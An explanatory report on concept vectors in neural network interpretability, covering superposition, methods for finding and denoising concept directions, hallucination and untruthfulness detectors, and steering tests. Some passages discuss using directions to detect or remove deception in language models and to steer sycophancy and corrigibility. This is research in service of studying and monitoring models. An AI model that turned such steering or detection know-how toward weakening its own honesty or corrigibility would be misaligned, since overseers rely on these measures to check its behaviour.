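# Using Concept Vectors to Make Chosen Representations in Neural Networks More Salient

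## What is a concept vector, and what makes a representation salient?

A concept vector is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that tracks an idea a person can name, such as "dishonesty", "French" or "dog". Researchers measure how far the network's activity points along this direction to judge whether the concept is present. They also push the activity along the direction to change what the network does. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, and much of it is called representation engineering. Most recent work is on large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, but much of the earlier work was on networks that process images.

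A network may represent a concept only weakly, or mixed with other concepts, and then both uses work less well. Researchers therefore try to make chosen concepts stand out.

### Activations and the residual stream

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes on a new list. The list at one layer for one input position is called an activation. In a language model the positions are tokens (words or pieces of words), so a ten-token sentence produces ten activations at every layer. Each activation usually has hundreds or thousands of entries and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

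Nearly all current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner mechanisms of networks, describe the transformer as a set of components that share one running activation, the residual stream. A layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Both read from the stream and add their results to it:

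stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This rule implies that the activation at any depth equals the token's initial list of numbers plus everything the components have added up to that point. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called normalisation.) The additive design matters for concept vectors because a vector that an experimenter adds to the stream travels on to the later layers just as the network's own contributions do.

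### Concepts as directions

In the simplest case, a single neuron, which is one number in the list, would represent one concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose value is high whenever the word is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and which shifts the output towards blue things when an experimenter increases its value. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer. Interpretability work has therefore moved from single neurons towards directions, which combine many neurons with different weights.

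Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that keeps its identity across contexts, and they allow for concepts that no human word fits. Concept vectors cover only the concepts we can name, and a network may not divide up the world the way our vocabulary does.

Concept vectors rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that an activation is approximately a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* with two numbers per concept. If the vector for *dogs* is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for *jump* is (0.6, 1.8), then the activation for *dogs jump* is their sum, (2.6, 1.5).

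In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) review the evidence that networks represent features linearly. In early word representations, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". In transformers, simple linear classifiers recover parts of speech and named entities with high accuracy. They find much stronger support for the weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are linear, than for the strong version, that all of them are. As evidence against the strong version, they cite networks that encode the state of a game board in a highly non-linear way.

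McCoy and colleagues raise a different problem. Addition ignores order, so a plain sum gives *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats* the same activation. A separate concept for every pairing of a word with a role (cats-as-subject, cats-as-object) would fix this, but they doubt that language models learn that many concepts. They propose instead that networks bind a vector for each word to a vector for its role. In a plain sum, a "dishonesty" direction would likewise indicate that dishonesty is present, but not whether the liar is the user, a character in a story or the model itself.

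### Superposition

A space of a thousand dimensions has at most a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. It could still store them by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out what the overlap costs. Suppose an experimenter reads a concept by projecting the activation onto a readout direction. The result has three terms:

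reading = signal + cross-talk + residual

The signal is the concept's own value, scaled by how well the readout lines up with the concept's direction. The cross-talk is the sum of the other active concepts' values, each multiplied by that concept's overlap with the readout. The residual is the part of the reading that the sum-of-concepts description doesn't capture. A concept is faint when its signal is small compared with the cross-talk, and a reading made up mostly of cross-talk mainly reflects other concepts.

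One of their examples represents three concepts as arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, a reading along its arrow gives 1 and readings along the other two give −0.5 each. A readout that discards negative values gets all three right, so three concepts fit into two dimensions. But if all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel to zero and the activation is identical to one with no concepts in it, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

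This explains why overlap can be useful. When few concepts are active at once, they rarely interfere with each other, so the network can store more of them with little loss. But overlap also makes the network harder to interpret. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes how a concept's reading then includes spurious activation unrelated to whether the concept is in the input.

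Overlap also means that a low score from a linear probe (a small classifier trained to predict a concept from activations) does not show that the concept is missing. Shi and colleagues consider two concepts stored in a single number, one as +1 and the other as −1. If each is present 1% of the time, independently, a readout that treats positive and negative values separately is wrong only when both occur together, about once in ten thousand inputs. The best linear readout explains only half the variation in each concept, however rare the concepts are. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) draws the same distinction more generally, between concepts that a network represents linearly and concepts that a linear readout can recover. Shi and colleagues find that a single linear readout that must handle every combination of active concepts needs a layer whose width grows nearly with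 the square of the number active at once. A method that searches for the smallest set of concepts that can explain the activation needs a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number.

It is not fully settled whether large language models use superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, cites small artificial networks as proof that superposition occurs in at least some situations. For full-sized models, Barez and colleagues still list it among the field's hypotheses. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a model uses superposition, because they can arise without any overlap between concept directions. Shi and colleagues take two perpendicular concept directions, each lying on its own neuron, and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

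In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe the activations of concept vectors as noisy and inconsistent. They found that transformers concentrate the most reliable evidence for a concept in a small number of very high activations.

### What researchers want from concept vectors

The stated aims fall into two groups. The larger group works with the network as it is. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) review more than 130 papers and describe two steps: identify how the model represents a concept, then steer that representation on new inputs. Bartoszcze and colleagues call these steps representation reading and representation control. Reading usually starts from contrasting inputs, such as instructions to be honest and instructions to lie. In both surveys,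 reading mainly serves to make control possible, though Wehner and colleagues add that steering can also check the reading. If steering along an "honesty" direction does not make the answers more honest, the direction was probably wrong or incomplete.

Sandy Fraser, an independent researcher, lists "known concept locations before deployment (no search required)" as a goal in a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects seek grants. Fraser proposes gently steering the network during training so that it represents a few important concepts, such as deception, where the developers chose. Fraser hopes that developers could then remove a dangerous capability without damaging the rest of the network. The argument for this approach appears in *SCA2*, by z0u, the code repository for the project's transformer stage. A concept may be spread over several redundant directions, so a search after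 training can miss some of them, and suppressing the ones it found may leave the concept working. On this view, no search after training can prove that it found every direction.

That argument concerns what searches cannot guarantee and does not show how often they fail in practice. It also depends on the nudge working as intended, but a network could put a concept in the chosen place and keep a second copy elsewhere.

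### Salience as a working term

Both camps want a chosen concept to stand out, but researchers have no agreed way to measure this. *An Introduction to Representation Engineering*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, lists the lack of agreed quality criteria for concept vectors among the field's open problems. This report therefore uses "salience" as a working term for a quantity with three parts.

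Readability is how accurately a simple readout recovers the concept from the activation. Prominence is how large the concept's component is relative to the whole activation. Use is how much the network's output changes when someone changes that component. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on a six-level scale. Readability is close to the level they call "accessibility", and use is close to "causal deployment". Prominence has no counterpart on the scale, perhaps because it describes the geometry of one activation and proves little by itself.

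*Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models* (2019) uses similar terms for different things. Its concept vector is the average representation of images with some attribute minus the average representation of images without it. The dot product of that vector with an image's representation gives the image's score. The saliency map shows which parts of the image affect that score, so saliency in this paper is a property of image regions.

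Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, come closer. For each pair of a neuron and a concept label, they define saliency as normalised mutual information, which measures from 0 to 1 how much the neuron's activation reveals about the label. Selectivity is that concept's share of the neuron's total saliency over all the concepts on the list. If a neuron scores 0.3 for heart failure and 0.1 for each of the two other diagnoses on the list, its selectivity for heart failure is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Removing one of the other diagnoses raises it to 0.75, although nothing in the network has changed. Knauer and colleagues acknowledge that selectivity depends on the size of the list. They tested the measures on TabPFN, a network for tabular data, with hospital emergency records as inputs and diagnosis codes as concepts, and found that fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly salient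 and selective.

Their saliency is similar to readability, but it applies to one neuron at a time, whereas a concept vector spans many. It also counts any statistical dependence, including kinds that a simple readout would miss. Selectivity compares concepts with one another and does not measure the size of a component, so it is not prominence. Neither saliency nor selectivity measures use, which would require changing a neuron and observing the effect on the predictions.

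### A small example

Suppose an activation is (0.6, 3, 4) and a concept's direction is (1, 0, 0). The concept's component is their dot product, 0.6, and the activation's length is √(0.36 + 9 + 16), about 5.04. The concept's prominence is measured by the cosine of the angle between the activation and the concept direction, which is the component divided by the length, about 0.12. This is low, and the concept accounts for about 1.4% of the activation's squared length.

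Readability differs from prominence and cannot be determined from a single activation. If the first component is 0.6 whenever the concept is present and 0 whenever it is absent, a cut-off at 0.3 classifies every input correctly, so readability is perfect even at a cosine of 0.12. Along (0, 1, 0), the component is 3 and the cosine is about 0.6. If that component is 3 on every input, the direction is prominent but cannot be used to distinguish one input from another. Cross-talk can also make the first component misleading. If another concept is present at strength 3 and its direction has a cosine of 0.2 with (1, 0, 0), it adds 0.6 to the first component, and the cut-off would classify the chosen concept as present when it is absent.

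How much the network uses a concept depends on what the later layers do with the activation. If the output is ten times the first number plus the other two, it is 6 + 3 + 4 = 13. Setting the first number to zero cuts the output to 7, so this faint component contributes nearly half of it. If the output is instead the sum of only the second and third numbers, it is 7 whether or not the concept is present, so the network doesn't use the concept at all, even though it is perfectly readable. Probes can mislead people for this reason, since a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses.

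Prominence can also change while the component stays the same. If the other two numbers shrink to 0.3 and 0.4, the cosine rises from 0.12 to about 0.77, even though the component is still 0.6. This matters because transformers rescale the residual stream before their layers process it, and a component that is a small share of the activation is still a small share after rescaling.

There are three ways to raise a concept's salience, and they act on different parts of it. The first is to build a cleaner readout without changing the network, which improves only readability. The second, steering, amplifies the concept's component while the network runs. This raises prominence directly, but it changes behaviour only where later layers use the direction. The third is to train the network so that the concept settles in a direction fixed in advance. Fraser and Wielopolski (2026) do this in *Sparse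 Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, with labels on fewer than 0.1% of the training examples for each concept.

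## How is a concept vector found, and how good is it?

Most methods for finding a concept vector start with inputs that contain the concept (positive examples) and inputs that lack it (negative examples). A researcher runs the network on both sets and records the activations at a chosen layer. An algorithm then finds a direction that separates the two sets of activations. The choice of algorithm matters, but many errors come from the examples.

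With a language model, the researcher must also choose which token's activation to record. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the activation at the last token of each example to represent the whole text.

### Difference in means

The simplest method subtracts one average from the other:

v = average positive activation − average negative activation

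To look for the concept in a new activation x, the researcher checks whether the dot product v · x exceeds a cut-off, such as the midpoint between the two sets' average scores. The method needs no training.

The weakness of subtracting the averages is that v contains every average difference between the positive and negative examples, including those unrelated to the concept. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first tracks the concept, and the second is 1 for questions and −1 for statements. The positive examples are (3, 1) and (5, 1), and the negative examples are (1, −1) and (1, 1). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 0), so v = (3, 1). The second coordinate of v is 1 only because both positive examples are questions and just one of the negative examples is.

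This contamination can change a reading. The midpoint cut-off for v = (3, 1) is 8. An activation whose first coordinate is 2.9 scores 9.7 if the sentence is a question and 7.7 if it is a statement, so only the question passes the cut-off, even though the concept is equally strong in both. Steering with v would also push the network slightly towards questions.

Matched pairs remove the accidental difference. For each positive example, the researcher writes a negative example that differs only in the concept, so whatever the two share cancels exactly when one is subtracted from the other. In this case, the researcher replaces the statement (1, −1) with a question, (1, 1). The two pair differences are then (2, 0) and (4, 0), which average to (3, 0).

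Researchers can match contrasting prompts only on the properties they think of. A common template for honesty asks the model to pretend to be either an honest or an untruthful person, then gives the same beginning of a true statement in both versions. Taking the difference between the two versions cancels the effect of the statement but not that of the instruction, so the resulting direction may partly track "the prompt asks for a lie" instead of lying itself.

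Matching also has a drawback, since it usually requires writing artificial text. Daniel Beaglehole of UC San Diego and colleagues sometimes got better vectors from real, unmatched text. To distinguish the physicist Isaac Newton from the American football player Cam Newton, they took sentences from the two men's Wikipedia articles. Those sentences also differ in topic, so a vector built from them probably mixes the person with the subject he is known for.

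### Linear and logistic probes

A probe learns a weight for each coordinate of the activation, and the list of weights w then serves as the concept vector. A logistic probe turns the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here b is a constant that sets the cut-off. Training chooses w and b to minimise

−average of [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (λ/2)|w|²

where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The first term penalises confident mistakes. The second keeps the weights small, and λ sets how strongly. A linear probe uses the same score w · x + b but fits it to the labels by least squares.

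The direction of w depends on λ. If λ is very large and the two sets are the same size, w points almost exactly along the difference in means. If λ is close to zero and a straight line can separate the sets, w points across the widest gap between them. In the example with four points, the widest gap runs from (1, 1) to (3, 1), so with λ close to zero the logistic probe's direction is (1, 0), which leaves out the accident. This works because the negative example (1, 1) is a question without the concept. A least-squares probe on the same four points gives a multiple of (3, 1), which includes the accident as much as the difference in means does.

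Logistic probes can also make contamination worse. If both negative examples were statements at (1, −1), the difference in means would be (3, 2), but the widest gap between the positive and negative examples would run along (1, 1). The probe would then give the accidental feature as much weight as the concept.

A direction that is good for reading a concept may be poor for steering it. Suppose every activation is c · (1, 0) + n · (1, 1), where c is the strength of the chosen concept and n the strength of another. The readout (1, −1) recovers c perfectly, because the other concept cancels. But (1, −1) equals 2 · (1, 0) − (1, 1), so adding it to an activation raises the chosen concept by two units and lowers the other by one. Beaglehole and colleagues describe the link between the two uses as an open question. They could often steer with directions found by classification, but they see no reason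 in principle why this should work. Zhao and colleagues suggest that difference in means is more robust than probe training because probe training is unstable.

### Principal components of contrast pairs

This method also starts from pairs of examples. It computes the difference d between the activations in each pair, then flips the sign of about half of the differences, chosen at random, so that their average is near zero. It then finds their top principal component, which is the unit vector u that maximizes the sum of (u · d)² over all pairs.

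The top principal component of the pair differences is the direction along which the pairs differ most, which may not be the direction along which they differ consistently. For example, two pairs might have differences (1, 4) and (1, −4). The concept adds 1 to the first coordinate both times, while something unrelated moves the second coordinate up in one pair and down in the other. The average difference is (1, 0), which is the concept's direction. But the sum of squares is 2 along the first coordinate and 32 along the second, so the top principal component is (0, 1), which is unrelated to the concept. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the researcher has to set it using the labels.

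### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that someone trains to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many:

a = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

reconstruction = a W_dec + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries of a to zero. The sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active features. Each row of W_dec is a direction in activation space and a candidate concept vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, Zhao and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features, or 32 for each number in the activation.

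The researcher must still find the feature that matches the chosen concept, for instance by checking which one best separates positive from negative examples. The autoencoder is trained for reconstruction and sparsity, so a concept that people name with one word can be spread over several features. The method also requires an autoencoder trained on the model, so the researcher must train one if none exists.

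### The Recursive Feature Machine

The Recursive Feature Machine can find directions that a linear method misses. Beaglehole and colleagues apply it to concept vectors in four steps.

1. Fit a predictor f of the label by kernel ridge regression. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two activations are, for example exp(−|x − x′|²). The prediction for a new activation is a weighted sum of its similarities to the n training examples, f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ). The weights are α = (K + μI)⁻¹ y, where K is the table of similarities between training examples, y the list of labels and μ a constant that limits overfitting.
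2. At each training example, compute the gradient gᵢ, which shows how the prediction changes when each coordinate changes. Then compute the average gradient outer product, G = (1/n) Σ gᵢ gᵢᵀ. This is a square table that records which directions affect the prediction most.
3. Transform the activations with the square root of G. This stretches the directions that affected the prediction and shrinks the others. Return to step 1 with the transformed activations. Beaglehole and colleagues repeat the cycle eight times at each layer.
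4. Take the top eigenvector of the final G. This is the direction u, of length 1, for which the average of (u · gᵢ)² is largest. The researcher chooses its sign so that higher readings go with positive labels.

If f is linear, its gradient is w everywhere, and the top eigenvector is w scaled to length 1, so the method gives the same direction as an ordinary probe. The methods differ when the relation between activation and concept is nonlinear. Suppose the concept is present when the first coordinate is 1 or −1 and absent when it is 0. The positive and negative examples then have the same average, so the difference in means is zero. A kernel predictor can learn something close to f(x) = x₁², whose gradients at the two positive points are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). These average to zero, but their outer products are identical, and the top eigenvector is (1, 0). This also limits steering, because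 in such a case neither way along the direction can be singled out as "more of the concept".

The method accepts graded labels, which difference in means and contrast pairs can't use. For example, Beaglehole and colleagues derived a sentiment vector from product reviews rated one to five stars. They could also take several eigenvectors per layer when a concept seemed to need more than one direction. For a task with six categories of hallucination, they took six.

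### How well the vectors detect a concept

Beaglehole and colleagues trained predictors at every layer, then another to combine the layers' scores. They compared this combined predictor with the best single layer and with language models that judge the text directly. The study appeared in *Science* in February 2026, according to MIT News. The detection figures below come from the first preprint version (February 2025) and may differ from the published ones.

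The main test was HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and hallucinated (false or invented) answers. On its question-answering part, with activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Recursive Feature Machines combined across layers scored 93.8%, and logistic probes combined the same way scored 93.5%. GPT-4o, used as a judge, scored 65.2%.

The more complicated of the two probing methods did almost no better than the simpler one here. Both did much better than GPT-4o, but the comparison is uneven. The probes had 3,997 labelled examples from the same benchmark, so they could learn whatever distinguishes its invented answers from its correct ones, including style, while GPT-4o had to rely on its own idea of a hallucination. GPT-4o is also far behind current models.

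Results vary more on the other test sets from the same preprint. The table shows F1 scores for activations from Llama-3.1-8B. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are positive) and recall (the share of positive items that the detector flags), and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Harmful content (AgentHarm) | Toxic content (ToxicChat) | Untruthful answers (TruthGen) |
|---|---|---|---|
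| Recursive Feature Machine, best layer | 0.814 | 0.566 | 0.881 |
| Linear probe, best layer | 0.783 | 0.648 | 0.887 |
| Logistic probe, best layer | 0.564 | 0.609 | 0.872 |
| Principal component of pairs | 0.667 | 0.160 | 0.850 |
| Recursive Feature Machines, combined by linear regression | 0.815 | 0.645 | 0.890 |
| Logistic probes, combined by logistic regression | 0.720 | 0.682 | 0.874 |
| Llama-3.1-8B asked directly | 0.575 | 0.426 | 0.845 |
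| GPT-4o asked directly | 0.127 | 0.544 | 0.899 |

No method is best on all three tasks. The Recursive Feature Machine scores much higher than the logistic probe on harmful content but lower on toxic content. On untruthful answers, all the probing methods score between 0.85 and 0.89. GPT-4o scores slightly higher, but it may have an advantage because earlier GPT models wrote many of the answers. On toxic content, a classifier built for the ToxicChat benchmark scores 0.772, higher than any of the general methods.

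The principal component of pairs is the least dependable method. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.034 on harmful content, while every other probing method scored at least 0.68. Combining layers mostly helped the weaker methods. It raised the logistic probe from 0.564 to 0.720 on harmful content but left the Recursive Feature Machine almost unchanged.

UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports the researchers' conclusion that models know more than they express in their answers. The fairest evidence compares reading a model's activations with asking the same model directly. Reading Llama's activations scored higher than asking Llama on every test set. Some of that gain may come from labelled training data that the model did not have when it answered. The gain can also be small, and on untruthful answers, asking Gemma-2-9B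 scored 0.887 while the best probing method scored 0.888.

### Whether a direction works on new kinds of data

A vector that reflects incidental features of its examples will tend to fail on different ones, so performance on new data is a better test. Beaglehole and colleagues applied the directions they had found on HaluEval's question-answering part to its "general" part. The best single-layer logistic probe scored 71.0% and the best single-layer Recursive Feature Machine scored 82.0%. The two methods differed more here than on the original task, where they had been almost level when combined across layers.

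The directions came from the old task, but the researchers still had labelled examples from the new one. Half of the general part served as validation data, which the procedure for combining layers uses to train its combining step.

Other studies disagree about how far a hallucination direction generalises. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reports that one direction in the residual stream separates hallucinated from supported passages across domains. The detector needs only one pass through a separate observer model, which can be comparatively small, and it does not need to know which model wrote the text. Removing the direction from a text-generating model, or adding it, changed the rate of hallucination, which is evidence that the model uses the direction as well as that the direction can be read. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*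 (2025) states the opposite conclusion in its title.

A detector for contextual hallucinations and a broad hallucination detector may be measuring different concepts. *A Single Direction of Truth* deals with contextual hallucinations, which are passages that lack support in the text the model was given. The activations could reflect whether a passage is supported by that text in much the same way whatever the topic. A broad detector also has to catch false statements about the world, which requires the model to know the relevant facts. "Hallucination" may therefore cover several concepts, and a single direction would fit some of them better than others.

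### Denoising a vector with a sparse autoencoder

One way to sharpen a vector is to clean the activations before computing it. Zhao and colleagues do this with a sparse autoencoder. They run the positive and negative examples through the autoencoder and score each feature:

s = |average in positives − average in negatives| / (variance in positives + variance in negatives)

A feature scores high if it differs clearly between the sets and varies little within them. The method multiplies the activations of the k highest-scoring features by a factor m, leaves the other features unchanged, and converts the result back into an ordinary activation. It then adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and computes a difference in means or trains a probe as usual.

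"Denoising" is a slightly misleading name. For a difference in means, the new vector equals the old one plus (m − 1) times the selected features' share of the difference, so the noise stays the same size while the selected part grows until it dominates. In the example with four points, suppose the autoencoder had one feature per coordinate. The concept's feature has an average difference of 3 and a total variance of 1, so it scores 3. The question feature has an average difference of 1 and the same total variance, so it scores 1. Selecting the top feature with m = 20 turns (3, 1) into (60, 1), which makes the accidental difference in the question coordinate a very small part of the vector.

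The method can't filter out an accidental difference between the positive and negative examples if that difference is perfectly consistent. If both negative examples were statements, the question feature would have an average difference of 2 and zero variance. Its score would be infinite, and the method would amplify it ahead of the concept.

The researchers tested the vectors by steering and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge the answers. The success rate is the number of answers with the desired behaviour under steering, minus the number without steering, divided by the 50 test prompts. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

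| Concept | Logistic probe | Denoised probe | Difference in means | Denoised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10% | 22% | 18% | 24% |
| Corrigibility (accepting changes by users) | 6% | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Preference for immediate reward | 14% | 18% | 12% | 18% |
| Positive product reviews | 18% | 22% | 38% | 44% |
| Left-leaning political text | 12% | 22% | 20% | 36% |
| Positive tweets | −2% | 8% | −2% | 2% |

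Denoising improved every entry, by 2 to 16 points. On Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, nine of the twelve entries changed by 2 points or less in either direction, two rose by 4 points and one rose by 14. With 50 prompts, one answer accounts for 2 points, so many of these changes could be due to chance.

The success rates are also capped. Llama already gave the desired answer to 34 of the 50 corrigibility prompts without steering, so the highest possible success rate was 32%. Difference in means reached 28% and the denoised version 30%, for totals of 48 and 49 desired answers, so this comparison had almost no room to show an improvement. For the political text on Gemma, all four methods scored the maximum of 16%.

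Another concern is that the denoised vectors have settings to tune and the ordinary ones don't. On Llama, the researchers tried seven values of k and five of m, or 35 combinations. They list one set of examples for building each vector and one for testing, but no third set for choosing the settings. If they chose settings by test performance, some of the denoised vectors' gain comes from having had more attempts. They acknowledge that finding good values is resource-intensive and that the best ones follow no simple pattern.

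They also ran the reverse experiment, amplifying the features outside the selected set. Steering usually got worse as the amplification increased, which supports their explanation that those features carry noise. In some cases it stayed about the same, which they attribute to relevant features that the selection had missed.

### Concept boundary vectors

*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) gives improving "the salience of these representations" as one reason to study them. Like any cleaner readout, the method can only make the representations easier to read. It assumes that the boundary between two concepts contains most of the information about how they differ.

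For each positive activation, the algorithm finds the nearest negative one, and for each negative activation, the nearest positive one. From these matches it keeps the pairs that lie opposite each other across the border between positive and negative activations. It subtracts the negative member of each pair from the positive member and scales the difference to length 1. It then fits one vector that is as similar as possible to all of these differences.

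On the four example points, the only pair that remains is (3, 1) and (1, 1), so the boundary vector is (1, 0) and the accidental second component disappears. The nearest-neighbour search has in effect found a matched pair. But the vector now depends on only two of the four points, and in a real dataset a few mislabelled examples near the boundary could strongly influence it.

Walker compared boundary vectors with concept activation vectors, which are probe weights, on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Each concept was a digit, and each vector pointed from one digit to another. In almost all cases, moving an activation along the boundary vector raised the network's score for the target digit more steeply than moving it along the probe vector. It also lowered the score for the original digit more. Making the network mistake a 0 for a 2 took a smaller change to the activation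 with the boundary vector, including for activations far from the border.

Doubling the length of a vector doubles its measured steepness, so the measure compares the two kinds of vector fairly only if they have the same length. A small change that flips the network's answer also isn't proof of a better concept vector, because the shortest route across a border can lead to an activation that the network labels "2" but that doesn't resemble the activation of any real 2. Walker himself describes the resulting images as adversarial inputs, meaning inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier.

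Walker also tested whether the vectors add up, so that the vector from 1 to 2 plus the vector from 2 to 3 points the same way as the vector from 1 to 3. Boundary vectors passed more often than probe vectors. Difference-in-means vectors always pass because the average for 2 cancels out, so this test can't show that boundary vectors are better than difference in means, the simplest method. Walker did not include difference in means in the comparison.

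The running time of the search for pairs also grows with the square of the number of examples. In a second experiment, on an image transformer with ten categories of photographs, the number of pairs fell in later layers, which raises the risk that the vector overfits to a few of them. Walker argues that the vectors stayed accurate and that the falling number gives information about the border. Neither experiment used a language model, and in both the concepts were categories that the network had learned to separate. A concept such as dishonesty, which no one trained the network to classify, may have a much messier border.

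### Choosing which tokens to read

The remaining source of noise is the choice of tokens. If the best evidence for a concept is in a few activations, as Goldberg and colleagues found, the last token of a text may carry little of it. Averaging over all the tokens avoids depending on one position but dilutes the signal. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, the concept has strength 5 on two of them and 0 on the rest, and each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging all 20 gives a signal of 0.5 and noise of about 0.22, a ratio of roughly 2. Averaging only the two relevant tokens gives a signal of 5 and noise of about 0.71, a ratio of roughly 7.

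It is hard to know which tokens are relevant, but the network's attention weights may help. At each position, an attention module gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much information the module takes from that token. A researcher could record activations only at the tokens with the highest weights, without changing the examples or the algorithm for finding the direction.

An attention weight shows where a module takes information from, but not what the information is about. A token can receive a high weight because of its position or grammatical role. Each layer also has many attention heads that weight the tokens differently, so the researcher has to choose among heads as well as layers. A researcher who picks the head that best separates the positive and negative examples may end up with one that tracks an incidental difference between them, as with the questions and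 statements. Testing the head on examples from a different source would reveal this, unless they share the same incidental difference.

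## What can a concept vector reveal about a network?

A network can represent a concept without using it, so a good detection score doesn't show whether the concept affects the output. To find out, researchers have to examine what the later layers do with the concept vector's direction.

### Measuring sensitivity to a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method for this called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). Suppose someone wants to know whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. They train a linear probe to separate one layer's activations for pictures of striped things from those for random pictures. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept vector v. "Striped" doesn't have to be one of the classifier's own categories.

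The method then measures how the zebra score changes when the activation moves a tiny step along v. This is the directional derivative:

S(x) = limit, as ε goes to 0, of [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the activation for picture x, and h is the function that the remaining layers compute from the activation to the zebra score. The TCAV score summarises the result over all the pictures of the class:

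TCAV score = zebra pictures with S(x) > 0 / all zebra pictures

Suppose activations have two coordinates, the zebra score is their product, and the concept vector v is (1, 0). The derivative of the zebra score along v is the second coordinate. Three zebra pictures with activations (2, 3), (1, 1) and (4, −1) have derivatives of 3, 1 and −1. Two of the three are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each derivative, not its size, so a concept that slightly raises the zebra score for every picture gets a higher TCAV score than one that strongly raises it for most of them.

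Any set of pictures yields a vector, and a meaningless vector can get a high score. If the network's zebra output responds to the activation in nearly the same way for every zebra picture, any direction will raise that output for almost all of them or lower it for almost all of them. A random direction would then score close to 1 about half the time. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, against different batches of random pictures, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. At one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test. Among the concepts that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important for zebras.

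A vector can pass this test and still matter little. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 500 runs has a standard error of about 0.0045, so even an average of 0.52 is significantly different from 0.5. The runs also use the same concept pictures, so if most of the striped things in them stand on grass, every run's vector will partly represent grass as well as stripes, and the test can't detect this.

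Kim and colleagues also checked TCAV on networks whose reliance on captions they could measure separately. They added captions to pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do badly. All four relied more on the picture for cabs, while for cucumbers the balance varied with the share of wrong captions. The TCAV scores closely matched both patterns. Fifty people also judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more, using saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

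TCAV has also helped explain errors. A network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal images often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. TCAV showed that the network's "mild" grade was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like the network to give these aneurysms less weight.

### Testing use by changing the activation

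When a language model reads a Spanish recipe, a probe could detect from its activations that the text is in Spanish, whether the task is to translate the recipe or count the eggs in it. But later layers may not use the direction that represents Spanish when the model is counting. Researchers test this by amplifying or removing the activations' component along the direction. If the output changes, the later layers respond to that direction.

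Adding a concept vector to a network's activations is a stronger test than a probe, but it can mislead. Suppose a concept's component c ranges from 0 to 2 on real inputs, and the output is 10 × max(0, c − 5). Both the output and its directional derivative are then zero on real inputs. Adding 6 to c raises the output to between 10 and 30. The experiment reveals a real property of the network, but one that doesn't affect its behaviour on real inputs, where c never exceeds 5.

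Removing one component at a time can fail to show that a network relies on a concept. Suppose two components, a and b, both equal 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and the output is the larger of the two. When the concept is present, removing either component alone leaves the output at 1, although the output depends entirely on the concept. The output changes only if we remove both.

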